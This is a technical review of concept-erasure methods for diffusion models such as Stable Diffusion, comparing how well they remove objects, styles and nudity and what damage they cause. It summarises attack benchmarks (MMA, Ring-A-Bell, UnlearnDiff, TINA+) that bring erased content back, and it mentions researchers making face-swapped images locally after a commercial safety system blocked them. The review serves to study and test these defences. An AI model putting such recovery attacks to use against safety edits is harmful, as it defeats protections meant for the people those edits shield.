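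Averages from later tests also don't help much in identifying which classes are harder to erase. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, even the least effective method kept the erased object from being the classifier's first choice in an average of 95.5% of pictures, but that average could include one class that was hard to erase among several easy ones.

### A second pass for stubborn classes

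Church and garbage truck also stood out for Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Their method, RECE, starts with a UCE edit and then looks for what the edit missed. If c is the target's text vector, RECE searches for another vector, c′, that makes the edited weights produce what the old weights produced for c. It minimises

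Σ ‖W_new c′ − W_old c‖² + λ ‖c′‖²

where the sum runs over all the key and value weights in the cross-attention layers. Like UCE's objective, this has an exact solution:

c′ = (λI + Σ W_newᵀ W_new)⁻¹ (Σ W_newᵀ W_old) c

In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, the search would find nothing, because the edited weights turn every word into a multiple of "painting". A real model has many more dimensions in which a concept can survive. Gong and colleagues found vectors that made a UCE-edited model draw the target again, although its name no longer did. RECE then erases the vector it finds, c′, with UCE's formula and can repeat the search and erasure several times.

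The second term in the objective limits the damage by keeping c′ short. Erasing a short c′ with RECE changes the weights only slightly, and erasing a c′ of zero would not change them at all. A larger λ makes c′ shorter, so the weights change less.

For Imagenette, Gong and colleagues set λ to 0.001 for church and garbage truck, which they describe as "challenging to erase using UCE", and to 0.1 for three easier classes. They left the other five unchanged because UCE had already brought them to zero.

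| Class | λ | Erased class: UCE | Erased class: RECE | Other nine: UCE | Other nine: RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.0 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Garbage truck | 0.001 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 78.7 | 65.4 |
| Parachute | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 77.4 | 79.1 |
| English springer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 78.9 | 77.8 |
| Golf ball | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |

The second pass removed most of the remaining churches without measurably lowering the score for the other classes. With the same λ, it removed every recognisable garbage truck but lowered the score for the other classes by 13.3 points. This loss is hard to see in the average over all ten classes, which fell only from 79.8% to 78.5%, but erasing garbage trucks accounts for the entire drop.

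Gong and colleagues chose these settings after seeing how well UCE erased each class, and they used the same accuracy scores to decide how many rounds to run. The table therefore shows what RECE can do when someone has already measured how hard each class is to erase. A developer erasing a new kind of object would have to measure this first or guess the settings.

### Many names for one thing

An edit that works on the word "cat" may not work on "kitten", which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to keep an object out of a model's pictures. This can't explain the Imagenette results, though, because the test prompts there contained the exact name the edit targeted.

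*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, a benchmark that measures both this problem and damage to similar concepts. Its more than 100 concepts are in small groups, each with a main concept to erase, such as "cat", and lookalikes that should survive, such as "tiger" and "lynx". Most groups also include other names for the main concept, or kinds of it, that should disappear with it, such as "kitten" and "tabby". A language model proposed the groups, and people removed concepts that image generators couldn't draw well even before erasure. Besides lookalike objects, the benchmark covers artists with similar styles, members of a common category (goldfish and guppy), and things that people mention together (sun and moon).

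Amara and colleagues tested ESD, UCE and three newer methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Receler adds small "eraser" layers after the cross-attention layers and trains them against prompts designed to bring the concept back. AdvUnlearn combines ESD's objective with training against similar prompts. MACE combines a closed-form edit with a small trained module for each concept. Each concept had more than ten prompts, from "a cat" to a cat playing in autumn leaves, and each model made ten pictures per prompt. CLIP then judged what the pictures showed. For the ten groups of lookalike objects, the average recognition rates in per cent were:

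| Method | Erased concept | Other names and kinds | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 |

All five methods erased a concept's other names less completely than the name they targeted. AdvUnlearn cut recognition of "cat" from 100% to 19%, but recognition of "kitten" only fell to 87%. UCE left 41.8% of the erased concepts, compared with 2.6% on Imagenette. The longer prompts, different objects and different classifier may each explain part of that gap. Whatever the cause, UCE's near-perfect Imagenette score doesn't carry over to the kind of prompt people write.

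Erasing "seal" with ESD or UCE unexpectedly made the model better at drawing seals. Recognition rose from 53% to 68% with ESD and to 74% with UCE, while recognition for "fur seal" fell from 95% to 53% and 55%. Receler and AdvUnlearn did remove seals, reducing recognition to 5% and 6%. "Seal" can also mean a wax stamp, so some of the original model's pictures may not have shown an animal, and the edits may have changed how often the model drew each meaning. Each rate is based on little more than 100 pictures, so chance could explain part of the rise with ESD, but it is a less likely explanation for the rise with UCE.

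Amara and colleagues removed a concept more effectively when they erased its other names along with its main name than when they erased the main name alone. Images of similar-looking concepts also had fewer visible flaws. Adding unrelated concepts to the edit brought neither benefit. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) also measures erasure under different names for the same object. In its tests, Concept Ablation failed to remove some objects fully even under their own names.

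### Broad and narrow classes

Breadth may explain why "church" is harder to erase than "French horn", since churches vary widely in appearance and French horns all look much the same. Gandikota and colleagues describe the trade-off between complete erasure and interference with other concepts as a problem of "large concepts". *Erasing with Precision* (2025), which compares 11 erasure methods, supports this idea. Most methods succeeded with proper nouns, such as the names of artists and characters, but some had difficulty with common nouns, especially "cat" and "dog".

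Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested much broader concepts in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. Their benchmark, SEE, sorts 79 kinds of object from MS-COCO into 11 categories, such as vehicles and food. It combines each object with sizes, colours and materials to make 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", or 5,056 in all. They made four pictures per prompt with the original model and with models edited by six methods: ESD, UCE, RECE, MACE, AdvUnlearn and SPM, which uses small add-on modules.

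Saha and colleagues found that erasing a whole category had little effect on its members. After each method erased "vehicle", CLIP still recognised a vehicle in 92% to 95% of the pictures made from prompts for cars, buses and so on, against 96% for the original model. In seven of the 11 categories, more than 80% of the pictures made from prompts for members still showed the category, whichever method was used. Models that no longer drew food when asked for "food" still drew it when asked for "a large pizza".

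The number of object types in a category doesn't by itself predict whether the category survives erasure. MS-COCO lists seven types under "kitchen" and five under "appliance", yet after UCE erased the categories, recognition was 63% for kitchen objects and 91% for appliances. "Kitchen" names a place, so CLIP may have been less likely to label a fork "kitchen" once the model stopped drawing a kitchen around it.

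An erased object can still appear when a prompt describes a variant of it. Erasing "bird" removed birds from pictures generated for "a bird" but not for "a red bird". Across all the variants of an erased object, CLIP still recognised the object in 23% of pictures with RECE, the best result, and 34% with SPM, the worst. The further a prompt was from the erased wording, the more often the object appeared.

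Erasing every variant of a class may help, but the result depends on whether the developer erases the variants together or one at a time. When Saha and colleagues erased all 63 variants of "couch" in a single edit, the models still drew couches. Erasing them one after another worked better, though models edited with RECE and MACE still produced some couch-like objects.

The breadth of a class explains the difference between "vehicle" and "car" better than it explains the differences within Imagenette. UCE struggled to erase garbage trucks and ESD-u struggled to erase parachutes, though neither class is obviously more varied than golf balls. A fair test would compare classes of known breadth using the same method, settings and standard of recognition, and Imagenette's ten classes weren't chosen for that.

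### Attributes that move to other objects

Erasing an object from a model can change other objects in its images. Saha and colleagues erased "bench" from models, then gave them prompts such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird". In some of the images, the bench was missing and the bird was made of wood.

The original model also puts attributes on the wrong object, which CLIP detected in 35% of its pictures. After erasure, the rate ranged from 52% with UCE to 61% with SPM. Cross-attention maps showed that the word "wooden" acted mainly on the bench in the original model but on the bird after the edit. The edit had changed how the model responded to "bench", but "wooden" was still in the prompt and still affected the picture. A test that only checks whether the bench is gone would count such a picture as a success.

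Saha and colleagues also found a strong correlation between scattered attention and failed erasure. When the model still generated a horse or couch after an attempt to erase it, attention for the object's name was scattered over irrelevant parts of the picture, including the background, whereas it stayed concentrated when the erasure worked. The correlation doesn't show that scattered attention causes the failure.

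### Overlap between concepts

The most precise explanation for interference is that concepts share parts of their text vectors. For a single target, the new weights that UCE calculates differ from the old ones by

ΔW = (v* − W_old c) cᵀ N⁻¹

where v* is again the desired output and N = ccᵀ + Σ ppᵀ is the bracket that UCE inverts. For any other word, with vector q, the output therefore moves in the same direction as the target's output. The distance it moves, as a fraction of the distance the target moves, is

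r = (cᵀ N⁻¹ q) / (cᵀ N⁻¹ c)

In the two-dimensional example, r is 0.8 for "Monet", so its output moves 0.8 times as far as the output for "Van Gogh". *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for concepts in the retain set. Including a concept in that set reduces the damage to it but doesn't rule it out, because UCE minimises the total error and can leave some error on each concept.

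Benchmark results match this prediction. In SEE, the more closely a concept's text vector resembled that of the erased concept, the worse the edited models drew it. Models edited to erase "blue couch" could no longer draw a blue chair. In EraseBench, erasing "cat" with Receler cut recognition of "tiger" from 100% to 27%. UCE damaged lookalikes least on average, but erasing "goat" with it still cut recognition of "sheep" from 99% to 37%. The same edit left Boer goats, a breed that should have disappeared, at 71%.

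Some damage to lookalikes doesn't show up in recognition rates. Eleven people compared pictures of lookalikes from the original model and from models edited with UCE. They generally preferred the quality of the originals and found fewer distortions in them. Amara and colleagues also tried to protect the lookalikes when erasing "cat" by adding "tiger", "panther" and similar animals to the retain set one by one. Pictures of those animals improved, but cats gradually came back. This is strong evidence for overlap, because protecting the lookalikes also restored the target.

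Two newer closed-form methods try to avoid this compromise by allowing only changes that leave the outputs for retained concepts unchanged or almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues use this approach on several versions of Stable Diffusion and on Flux, and report that it preserves other concepts better than existing methods while erasing targets at least as well. *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds different limits for different layers of the U-Net, because some layers deal mainly with textures and edges and others with whole objects.

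Overlap still makes erasure harder in these methods, because the edit can use only the part of the target's vector that lies outside the space spanned by the retained concepts. In the formula that Zhang and colleagues derive, the size of the change to the weights is inversely proportional to the length of that part. If overlap with neighbouring concepts leaves it a tenth as long, the change has to be ten times as large. The larger change still protects the neighbours listed for retention, but it may damage concepts that were not listed.

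Overlap is a less convincing explanation for damage to unrelated objects. After erasing "cat", "goat" or "seal", all five methods in EraseBench still drew recognisable houses and hot air balloons in every case. Yet in the Imagenette test, removing either French horns or garbage trucks with ESD-u lowered accuracy on the other nine classes by about 26 points, although the test includes no other instrument or vehicle. The Imagenette test may be stricter, since ResNet-50 had to pick the right label out of 1,000, while a distorted house is still easy to recognise.

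Nor does overlap explain why UCE left some churches and garbage trucks. With an empty retain set, the only other vectors in N are the artificial ones that keep it invertible. If each of these has weight w, the edit moves the target's output towards v* by a fraction

‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + w)

of the distance between them. This depends only on the length of the target's vector, so "church" and "French horn" should respond almost equally if their vectors are about equally long. The difference must arise somewhere else. One possibility is that the edit uses the vector for the class name alone, while the test prompt is "an image of a church", and the surrounding words change the vector. If they change it more for "church" than for "French horn", the edit would fit the test prompt less well. Comparing the two vectors for each of the ten classes would be a simple way to find out.

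## How the choice of data changes the edit and its test results

Concept erasure depends on data in three ways. The developer chooses words, and sometimes pictures, to make the edit. Whoever tests the edited model chooses the prompts and a detector to judge the results. The model learned from a training set that neither of them chose. When two papers disagree about a method, differences in any of these may be the reason.

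### The anchor

Many erasure methods redirect every target concept to the same anchor, such as an empty prompt or "a photo". *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* tests whether this is a good choice. The researchers took 25 ImageNet classes in five groups (dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment). They erased one class from each group seven times, with a different anchor each time: a synonym, two close relatives, the general category, two unrelated things, and an empty prompt. After each edit, they generated 500 pictures of every class and counted how often the correct label was among a classifier's top five predictions.

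Synonym anchors damaged other classes the least but also erased the least, since "waste collection vehicle" produces much the same picture as "garbage truck". Unrelated anchors did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Apart from synonyms, the anchors that preserved other classes best in all five groups were close relatives, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck.

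In Concept Ablation, Kumari and colleagues usually replace the target with an anchor concept that names its general category, but this choice did worse than one might expect. Replacing English springers with "dog" still damaged other breeds, and replacing garbage trucks with "truck" erased slightly less of the target than other anchors did.

UCE's formula suggests why a near anchor helps. With a single target, the edit shifts every other word's output in proportion to the distance between the target's old output and the anchor's. Choosing an anchor half as far away halves these shifts, and the target still moves onto the anchor as fully as before. Similar reasoning probably applies to fine-tuning, although the formula doesn't describe it exactly.

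How closely a replacement can resemble the erased concept depends on the purpose of the edit. In a test that uses a classifier, a Clumber spaniel counts as a successful replacement for an English springer. A developer who has to remove a copyrighted cartoon character would be unlikely to accept a close lookalike.

The paper's own method, AGE, searches for the anchor automatically. Writing a for the anchor, it uses the sum

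‖ε_new(c) − ε_old(a)‖² + λ ‖ε_new(a) − ε_old(a)‖²

The first term compares the edited model's prediction for the target with the original model's prediction for the anchor. The second measures how far the anchor's prediction has drifted. At each step, the program first changes the anchor a to make the sum larger, then adjusts the weights to make it smaller. Making the first term large rules out synonyms of the target, while making the second large picks out the concepts that the edit is damaging most, which are usually closely related to the target. The anchor can be a blend of several words from the 100 entries in a word list whose text vectors are closest to the target's.

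The choice of word list turned out to matter a great deal. The researchers tried four lists when erasing five Imagenette classes at once:

| Word list | Target absent from top five guesses | Retained class among top five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet labels | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| 3,000 common English words | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 49,408 word fragments used by CLIP | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| 100 lookalikes suggested by ChatGPT | 41.8% | 96.5% |

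On the same test, ESD scored 88.9% and 56.1%. The ChatGPT list, which contained objects that resemble the target, preserved other classes best but often failed to erase the target. For "church", the search selected anchors such as "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine". In a separate check, the classifier labelled 80% of the original model's chapel pictures as churches.

The ImageNet list gave the best balance, and the paper uses it for its main object tests. But the list consists of the same labels that the classifier chooses from, so it suits this test unusually well. A developer erasing something outside ImageNet might get results closer to those for the list of common words.

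The anchor also affects which parts of a broad concept survive. When the target was nudity, the search passed through "model", "drawing" and "toy". CLIP associates these words more with feet than with breasts or genitals, and the edited model still generated bare feet, while the other body parts mostly disappeared.

### Why a longer retain set can backfire

In the two-dimensional example, UCE turned "Van Gogh" (1, 0) into "painting" (0, 1) and retained "painting", but "Monet" moved from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4). The obvious remedy is to add "Monet" to the retain set. The bracket that UCE inverts then becomes

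ccᵀ + Σ ppᵀ = [[1.64, 0.48], [0.48, 1.36]]

and the new weights are

W = [[0.32, 0.24], [0.68, 0.76]]

| Word | Desired output | "Monet" not retained | "Monet" retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.32, 0.68) |
| painting | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| Monet | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.40, 1.00) |

"Van Gogh" now keeps 0.32 of its old direction, and "Monet" is still halfway between its original output and the damaged one. The edit neither fully erases "Van Gogh" nor fully preserves "Monet", and it also pushes "painting" a little towards Van Gogh. By UCE's standard this is still the best answer, because the total squared error falls from 1.28 to 0.64, even though it is now spread over all three words.

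Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, replace this compromise with a strict rule: the edit may not change the output of any retained concept. A change to the weights meets the rule if it acts only in directions that no retained concept uses. Mathematicians call the set of such directions the null space. To find it, the program breaks the table Σ ppᵀ down into perpendicular directions, each with a number (its singular value) that measures how much the retained concepts use it. Directions with a value of zero are free. If P is the matrix that keeps only the free part of a vector, SPEED minimises

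Σ ‖(W_old + ΔP)c − v*‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

where Δ is the change to the weights and the second term keeps that change small. For every retained concept p, Pp is zero, so its output stays exactly the same.

The number of free directions is the length of the text vectors minus the number of independent directions in the retain set. In the two-dimensional example, retaining "painting" leaves one free direction, which is enough to move "Van Gogh". Retaining "Monet" as well leaves none, so no edit is possible under the rule and "Van Gogh" stays at (1, 0).

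Stable Diffusion 1.4's text vectors have 768 numbers, so retaining 768 independent concepts exactly would block every edit. For artists' styles, Li and colleagues start from a list of 1,734 entries, and their list of fictional characters, collected from Wikipedia, has 1,352. To make room for edits, they also treat a direction as free if its singular value is small (below 0.1 when erasing only a few concepts), which means retained concepts can change slightly.

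Li and colleagues therefore shorten the list. They calculate an edit that protects no concepts, measure how far it would move each retained concept, and keep only those it would move more than average. They then add slight variations of the remaining concepts, made by shifting their vectors in the direction that least affects the layer's output. They also require the edit to leave the outputs unchanged for the empty prompt and for the marker that opens every prompt.

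Van Gogh's style was erased with different versions of the method to see what each step contributes. A lower CLIP score for Van Gogh prompts means better erasure. FID measures the difference between pictures in the styles of Picasso, Monet, Gauguin and Caravaggio before and after the edit.

| Version | Van Gogh: CLIP score | Other painters: average FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.75 | – |
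| Full retain set | 27.20 | 50.4 |
| Also fixing the empty prompt and opening marker | 27.20 | 48.2 |
| Also shortening the retain set | 26.68 | 38.0 |
| Also adding random variations | 26.30 | 32.6 |
| Adding directed variations instead | 26.29 | 29.4 |

Shortening the list improved both erasure and preservation. With the full list, the strict rule changed the other painters more than UCE did (UCE averaged 44.5), although UCE erased Van Gogh less. When Li and colleagues shortened the list further by raising the cut-off, erasure improved again, but the other painters changed more because the list covered too little. Preservation also got worse when they used 20 variations per concept instead of 10.

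The results also depended on which weights the edit changed. UCE edits both the keys and the values in cross-attention, while SPEED edits only the values. When Li and colleagues let SPEED edit the keys too, the FID for Picasso rose from 35.9 to 48.4 with almost no gain in erasure. Part of SPEED's advantage over UCE may therefore come from editing only the values and not from the null space. SPEED also wasn't better in every comparison. When the target was Picasso, UCE changed Monet's style less, with an FID of 16.7 against SPEED's 19.9.

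CARE, a method from 2026, runs into the same conflict without editing any weights. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* describes how it changes the value vectors of the words in a prompt during generation. For each word, it removes the part of the vector that lies along the direction

d = ((1/M) Σ bbᵀ + γI)⁻¹ t

Here t is the target's value vector, the b's are the value vectors of M retained concepts, and a larger γ means the method protects those concepts less. When γ is large, d points along t and the method removes the target completely. As γ approaches zero, d approaches a direction perpendicular to the b's.

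In the two-dimensional example, with full protection and "Monet" as the only retained concept, d points along (0.6, −0.8). Removing that direction from "Van Gogh" leaves (0.64, 0.48), which is 0.8 times "Monet", so the erased concept now points in the same direction as the retained one.

With too much protection, the method barely erased Bruce Lee. At γ = 0.05, the CLIP score for his name was 29.99, close to that of the unedited model. At γ = 0.2, it fell to 17.19. Replacing the usual retained concepts with ones closely related to Lee raised the score to 22.88. Pictures of Tom Cruise, used to check for damage, also changed more, with an FID of 9.98 instead of 6.53.

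This matches the result from Amara and colleagues, in which the model generated the erased cats again when tigers and panthers were retained. A close relative of the target is a good anchor because it keeps the edit small, but it is difficult to retain because the edit has to separate it from the target.

### Adding pictures to the edit

Another approach is to describe the target better. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* first tried erasing nudity with ESD and longer and longer lists of terms, but erasure soon stopped improving and FID got worse. Amara and colleagues had more success adding other names for a concept. The difference may lie in the target, since most objects have only a few other names, while nudity can appear for prompts with no obvious connection to it. In two of the first paper's examples, the words "rhodesian" and "birth" triggered it.

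The paper's method, Co-Erasing, keeps ESD's training goal but describes the concept to erase with pictures as well as a word. For nudity, the original model generates 200 pictures. At each training step, the program picks one and feeds it into the cross-attention layers through a separate image branch, alongside the text. Only training uses this branch, so the finished model has the same structure as the original.

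Pictures contain more than the target, such as the trees around a church, so a refinement step uses the word "church" to pick out the parts that match it. In the paper's example, these are the cross and the Gothic windows. ESD also tended to remove crosses while leaving the rest of the church, so this step may not help remove the building itself.

The table shows results for nudity. Attackers wrote some of the prompts by hand and used a program to optimise others.

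| Description of the target | Handwritten prompts that succeed | Optimised prompts that succeed | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 20.4% | 76.1% | 17.3 |
| Word and pictures | 4.3% | 32.6% | 23.0 |
| Word and refined pictures | 0.9% | 17.0% | 18.8 |

Using pictures made the erasure much more thorough, and the refinement step undid most of the harm to ordinary images. The source of the pictures also mattered. With real photographs, 14.4% of the handwritten prompts and 33.9% of the optimised ones succeeded, and FID was 23.9. The researchers' explanation is that the model's own pictures better represent what it has learned. But the photographs came from a collection of scraped pornography, so their content may also have differed from that of the generated pictures.

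Co-Erasing still gives the model only examples of what to avoid. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also gives it examples of the desired result, using pairs of pictures that differ as little as possible except for the target. For Van Gogh, the second picture is a realistic version of the same scene. For Taylor Swift, it has an invented face, and for nudity it has added clothing. The study used 1,000 pairs for Van Gogh (made from 100 originals), 50 pairs for Swift and 109 for nudity.

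The training starts from the compressed original z_src and adds noise ε to get z_t = α z_src + σε, where α and σ set the amounts of picture and noise. Normally the model would learn to predict ε. VisualErase instead trains it to predict

ε_target = (z_t − α z_ref) / σ

where z_ref is the compressed version of the second picture. Suppose α is 0.8, σ is 0.6, the noise is 0.5, and one of the numbers is 1.0 in the original and 0.4 in the second picture. The noisy value is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so the model should predict (1.1 − 0.32) / 0.6 = 1.3. The model thus learns to treat the difference between the two pictures as extra noise, and removing that noise produces the second picture.

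VisualErase trains this prediction both with the original's prompt and with an empty one. Xiang and colleagues tested the effect with TINA+, an attack that recovers erased concepts without using words. TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases after training with the prompt alone, in 2% after training with the empty prompt alone, and in none after training with both. FID rose to 22.0, but a further term that keeps predictions for the second pictures unchanged lowered it to 14.7, near the original model's 14.0.

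TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD's edited model in 60% of cases, which is reason for caution about edits based only on words. But Xiang and several colleagues worked on both TINA+ and VisualErase, so they could design VisualErase with TINA+ in mind, an advantage the other methods lacked.

Picture pairs are harder to obtain than a list of words. In September 2026, Xiang and colleagues asked a commercial GPT-based service to replace Taylor Swift's face in a picture. Its safety system blocked the result, then rejected a reworded request because it involved a public figure. They made their pairs with image models on their own computers instead.

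### How tests change the ranking

Nudity counts such as ESD-u's drop from 796 pictures to 134 on the I2P prompts depend on a setting in the detector. NudeNet gives each detection a confidence score, and researchers choose the threshold above which a detection counts. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports the percentage of I2P pictures with exposed body parts at four thresholds:

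| Method | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 13.84 | 9.27 | 4.74 | 1.68 |
| UCE | 6.87 | 3.42 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| ESD | 5.32 | 2.36 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| AGE | 5.06 | 1.53 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 reduces ESD's count from about 250 pictures to 11. ESD does better than UCE at 0.3 and 0.5 but worse at 0.7 and 0.8. Its lead at 0.5 is about 50 pictures, while UCE's lead at 0.7 is about three, which could easily be chance. Concept Ablation comes last at every threshold.

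Changing the prompts has a larger effect. Li and colleagues tested several methods on I2P and on three benchmarks of deliberate attacks. MMA and Ring-A-Bell attack without access to the edited model's weights, while UnlearnDiff uses them. The figures are the percentages of attempts in which NudeNet found nudity, at a threshold of 0.6:

| Method | I2P | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
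| UCE | 24 | 38 | 39 | 80 |
| MACE | 21 | 4 | 5 | 67 |
| SPEED | 20 | 24 | 20 | 75 |
| RECE | 14 | 20 | 18 | 65 |
| AdvUnlearn | 4 | 0 | 0 | 21 |

RECE beats MACE on I2P, but MACE is far better on MMA and Ring-A-Bell, and they are about equal on UnlearnDiff. A developer worried about accidental nudity would choose RECE, and one worried about MMA or Ring-A-Bell attacks would choose MACE. AdvUnlearn leads on all four benchmarks, so not every ranking depends on the prompts. Li and colleagues also tried a version of SPEED that, like RECE, searches for what the edit missed. This reduced SPEED's figures to 10, 1, 0 and 45.

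The same method can also score very differently in different papers. UCE left nudity in 24% of I2P pictures in this test, but in only 3.42% in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, which used a lower threshold of 0.5. The lower threshold should have given the higher figure, so the two teams must have used different prompts, counted differently or set up UCE differently. Results for ESD-u differ in a similar way between the ESD and UCE papers.

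Xiang and colleagues question NudeNet itself. They found that it flagged armour, puppets, covered people and blurred areas as nudity. They therefore built a stricter judge, which combines NudeNet with LlavaGuard, a model that answers questions about pictures, and counts only recognisable anatomy. The two judges gave these percentages for ordinary prompts, with NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45:

| Method | NudeNet alone | Stricter judge |
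|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.1 | 35.6 |
| UCE | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| ESD | 21.2 | 2.5 |
| VisualErase | 1.7 | 0.0 |

ESD leads UCE under NudeNet, but the order reverses under the stricter judge. The percentages are consistent with a set of 118 cases, so these leads amount to only four and three cases, too few to rank the methods. The original model's figure changes far more, falling from 94.1% under NudeNet to 35.6% under the stricter judge for the same pictures.

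The stricter judge is biased too. On 83 pictures with known answers, it raised no false alarms but missed four of the 19 that showed recognisable nudity. It also counts strong blur as success, and VisualErase sometimes blurs bodies instead of clothing them. In one attack, NudeNet flagged nudity in 30.5% of VisualErase's cases, while the stricter judge flagged none. A service that wants no trace of nudity may prefer NudeNet's figure, while one that cares only about explicit content may prefer the stricter judge's.

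Object classifiers make mistakes too. After Xiang and colleagues erased tench, the classifier still labelled fishing scenes, blurred objects and other fish as tench. They decided not to publish a score. After ESD-u, a classifier still labelled 9.6% of pictures as tench, and some of those may not have shown one either.

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports that the classifier's first guess was right for only 5.4% of the original model's pictures of cassette players, but the correct label was among its top five guesses for 96.6%. This supports the suspicion that the low scores for cassette players in the ten-class test came from the classifier confusing similar labels, not from bad pictures.

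Two erasure methods can rank in opposite order even on the same ten classes. When the earlier tests erased one class at a time, UCE preserved the other nine better than ESD-u. When *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* erased five at a time, the remaining five were recognisable in 23.4% of pictures with UCE and 41.2% with ESD. Differences in settings may explain part of the reversal, but a developer who relied on the single-class tests would have picked the wrong method for erasing several classes.

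CLIP scores can exaggerate differences that people hardly notice. When Li and colleagues erased Snoopy, the CLIP score was 18.4 with RECE and 23.5 with SPEED, which suggests that RECE erased him much more thoroughly. But when 30 people judged pictures made after erasing Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob, they said the target was gone in 98.8% of votes for RECE and 98.5% for SPEED. RECE scored lower partly because it replaced the character with something less related to the prompt, such as an empty landscape.

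### From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to other models

Most of these measurements come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, including all the 2026 scores for CARE and VisualErase. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* repeats some of its experiments on version 2.1, which has a different text encoder and training set. On that version, erasing a concept also mainly damaged closely related concepts, and the choice of anchor had similar effects.

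However, AGE's advantage over ESD shrank from 32 percentage points on version 1.4 to nine on version 2.1. Retained objects were recognisable in 73.6% of pictures with AGE and 41.2% with ESD on version 1.4, compared with 62.5% and 53.5% on version 2.1. AGE's results on version 2.1 also varied by about 13 points between the four sets of classes, so even the smaller advantage is uncertain. ESD did less damage to version 2.1 than to version 1.4 but also erased slightly less. The researchers could not get UCE to work on version 2.1, so there is no comparison for closed-form edits.

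The evidence for newer models is more limited. Li and colleagues used SPEED to turn Superman into Batman on SDXL, a larger successor to these models, and adapted it to the transformer in Stable Diffusion 3. They published example pictures from both models but no scores, so their results show that the edit can work there but not how often it does. Zhang and colleagues did test their own closed-form method, which uses a similar constraint, on Flux, but a developer can't use that result to predict how ESD, UCE or SPEED would rank there.

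Models also differ in their training data, but there is little evidence on whether a concept that appeared in millions of training pictures is harder to erase than a rare one. The closest evidence comes from *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. In version 1.4, pictures of "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small structure that holds church bells) got worse whatever concept was erased, even Taylor Swift or nudity. The model drew both classes poorly even before erasure, with the right label among a classifier's top five guesses for only about 60% to 80% of pictures. In version 2.1, the two fragile classes were "bell cote" and "projector".

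Rarity in the training data could explain this fragility, but the researchers measured how well the model drew each class, not how often it had appeared in training. The same small decline in quality will also make the classifier miss more pictures from a class it barely recognises than from one it recognises easily. The finding concerns accidental damage, not the difficulty of erasing a common concept on purpose. Researchers could test whether common concepts are harder to erase by counting how often each concept appears in the public captions used to train Stable Diffusion, then comparing the counts with erasure scores from one method at fixed settings.

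## How long one erasure takes

Published times for erasing one concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4 range from about a second to more than eight hours, mostly because methods differ in how often they have to run the image generator. Erasure by fine-tuning may run it tens of thousands of times, while a closed-form edit doesn't run it at all.

### Where ESD's hour goes

Amara and colleagues measured an average of 0.887 GPU-hours, or 53 minutes, to erase one concept with ESD on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. ESD trains for 1,000 steps, so each step takes about 3.2 seconds.

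Counting U-Net passes gives a rough idea of what takes up those seconds. In each pass, the U-Net runs once to predict noise. The counts below are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that ESD denoises in 50 steps with guidance.

- **Making an example.** The edited copy denoises a picture up to a random point, on average halfway, which takes 25 denoising steps. Guidance needs two predictions per step, so this costs 50 passes.
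- **Setting the goal.** The frozen copy predicts the noise with and without the prompt, which costs two passes.
- **Learning.** The edited copy predicts the noise once, and the program then works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change. Working backwards costs about twice as much as predicting, so this counts as three passes.

That makes 55 passes per training step and 55,000 for the whole erasure. Generating one picture takes 100 passes, so erasing one concept takes about as much computation as generating 550 pictures. About nine tenths of the passes are used to make examples. Without guidance, the total would be 30,000 passes, most of them still used to make examples.

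ESD can't prepare these examples in advance, because it generates each one with the copy as updated by the previous step. Concept Ablation generates its pictures beforehand and trains for only 100 steps. On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, Gong and colleagues timed Concept Ablation at 1,400 seconds and ESD at 3,720.

### Why closed-form edits take seconds

UCE never runs the U-Net. Its most demanding step is inverting a 768 × 768 matrix, which takes roughly 768³, or 450 million, multiplications. A modern graphics processor can do trillions of such operations per second, so this step should be fast even if the program repeats it for every layer.

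Amara and colleagues measured 0.00121 GPU-hours for UCE, or 4.4 seconds, about 730 times faster than ESD. Gong and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds. The inversion can account for only a small part of either time, so most of it probably goes into encoding the words and moving data.

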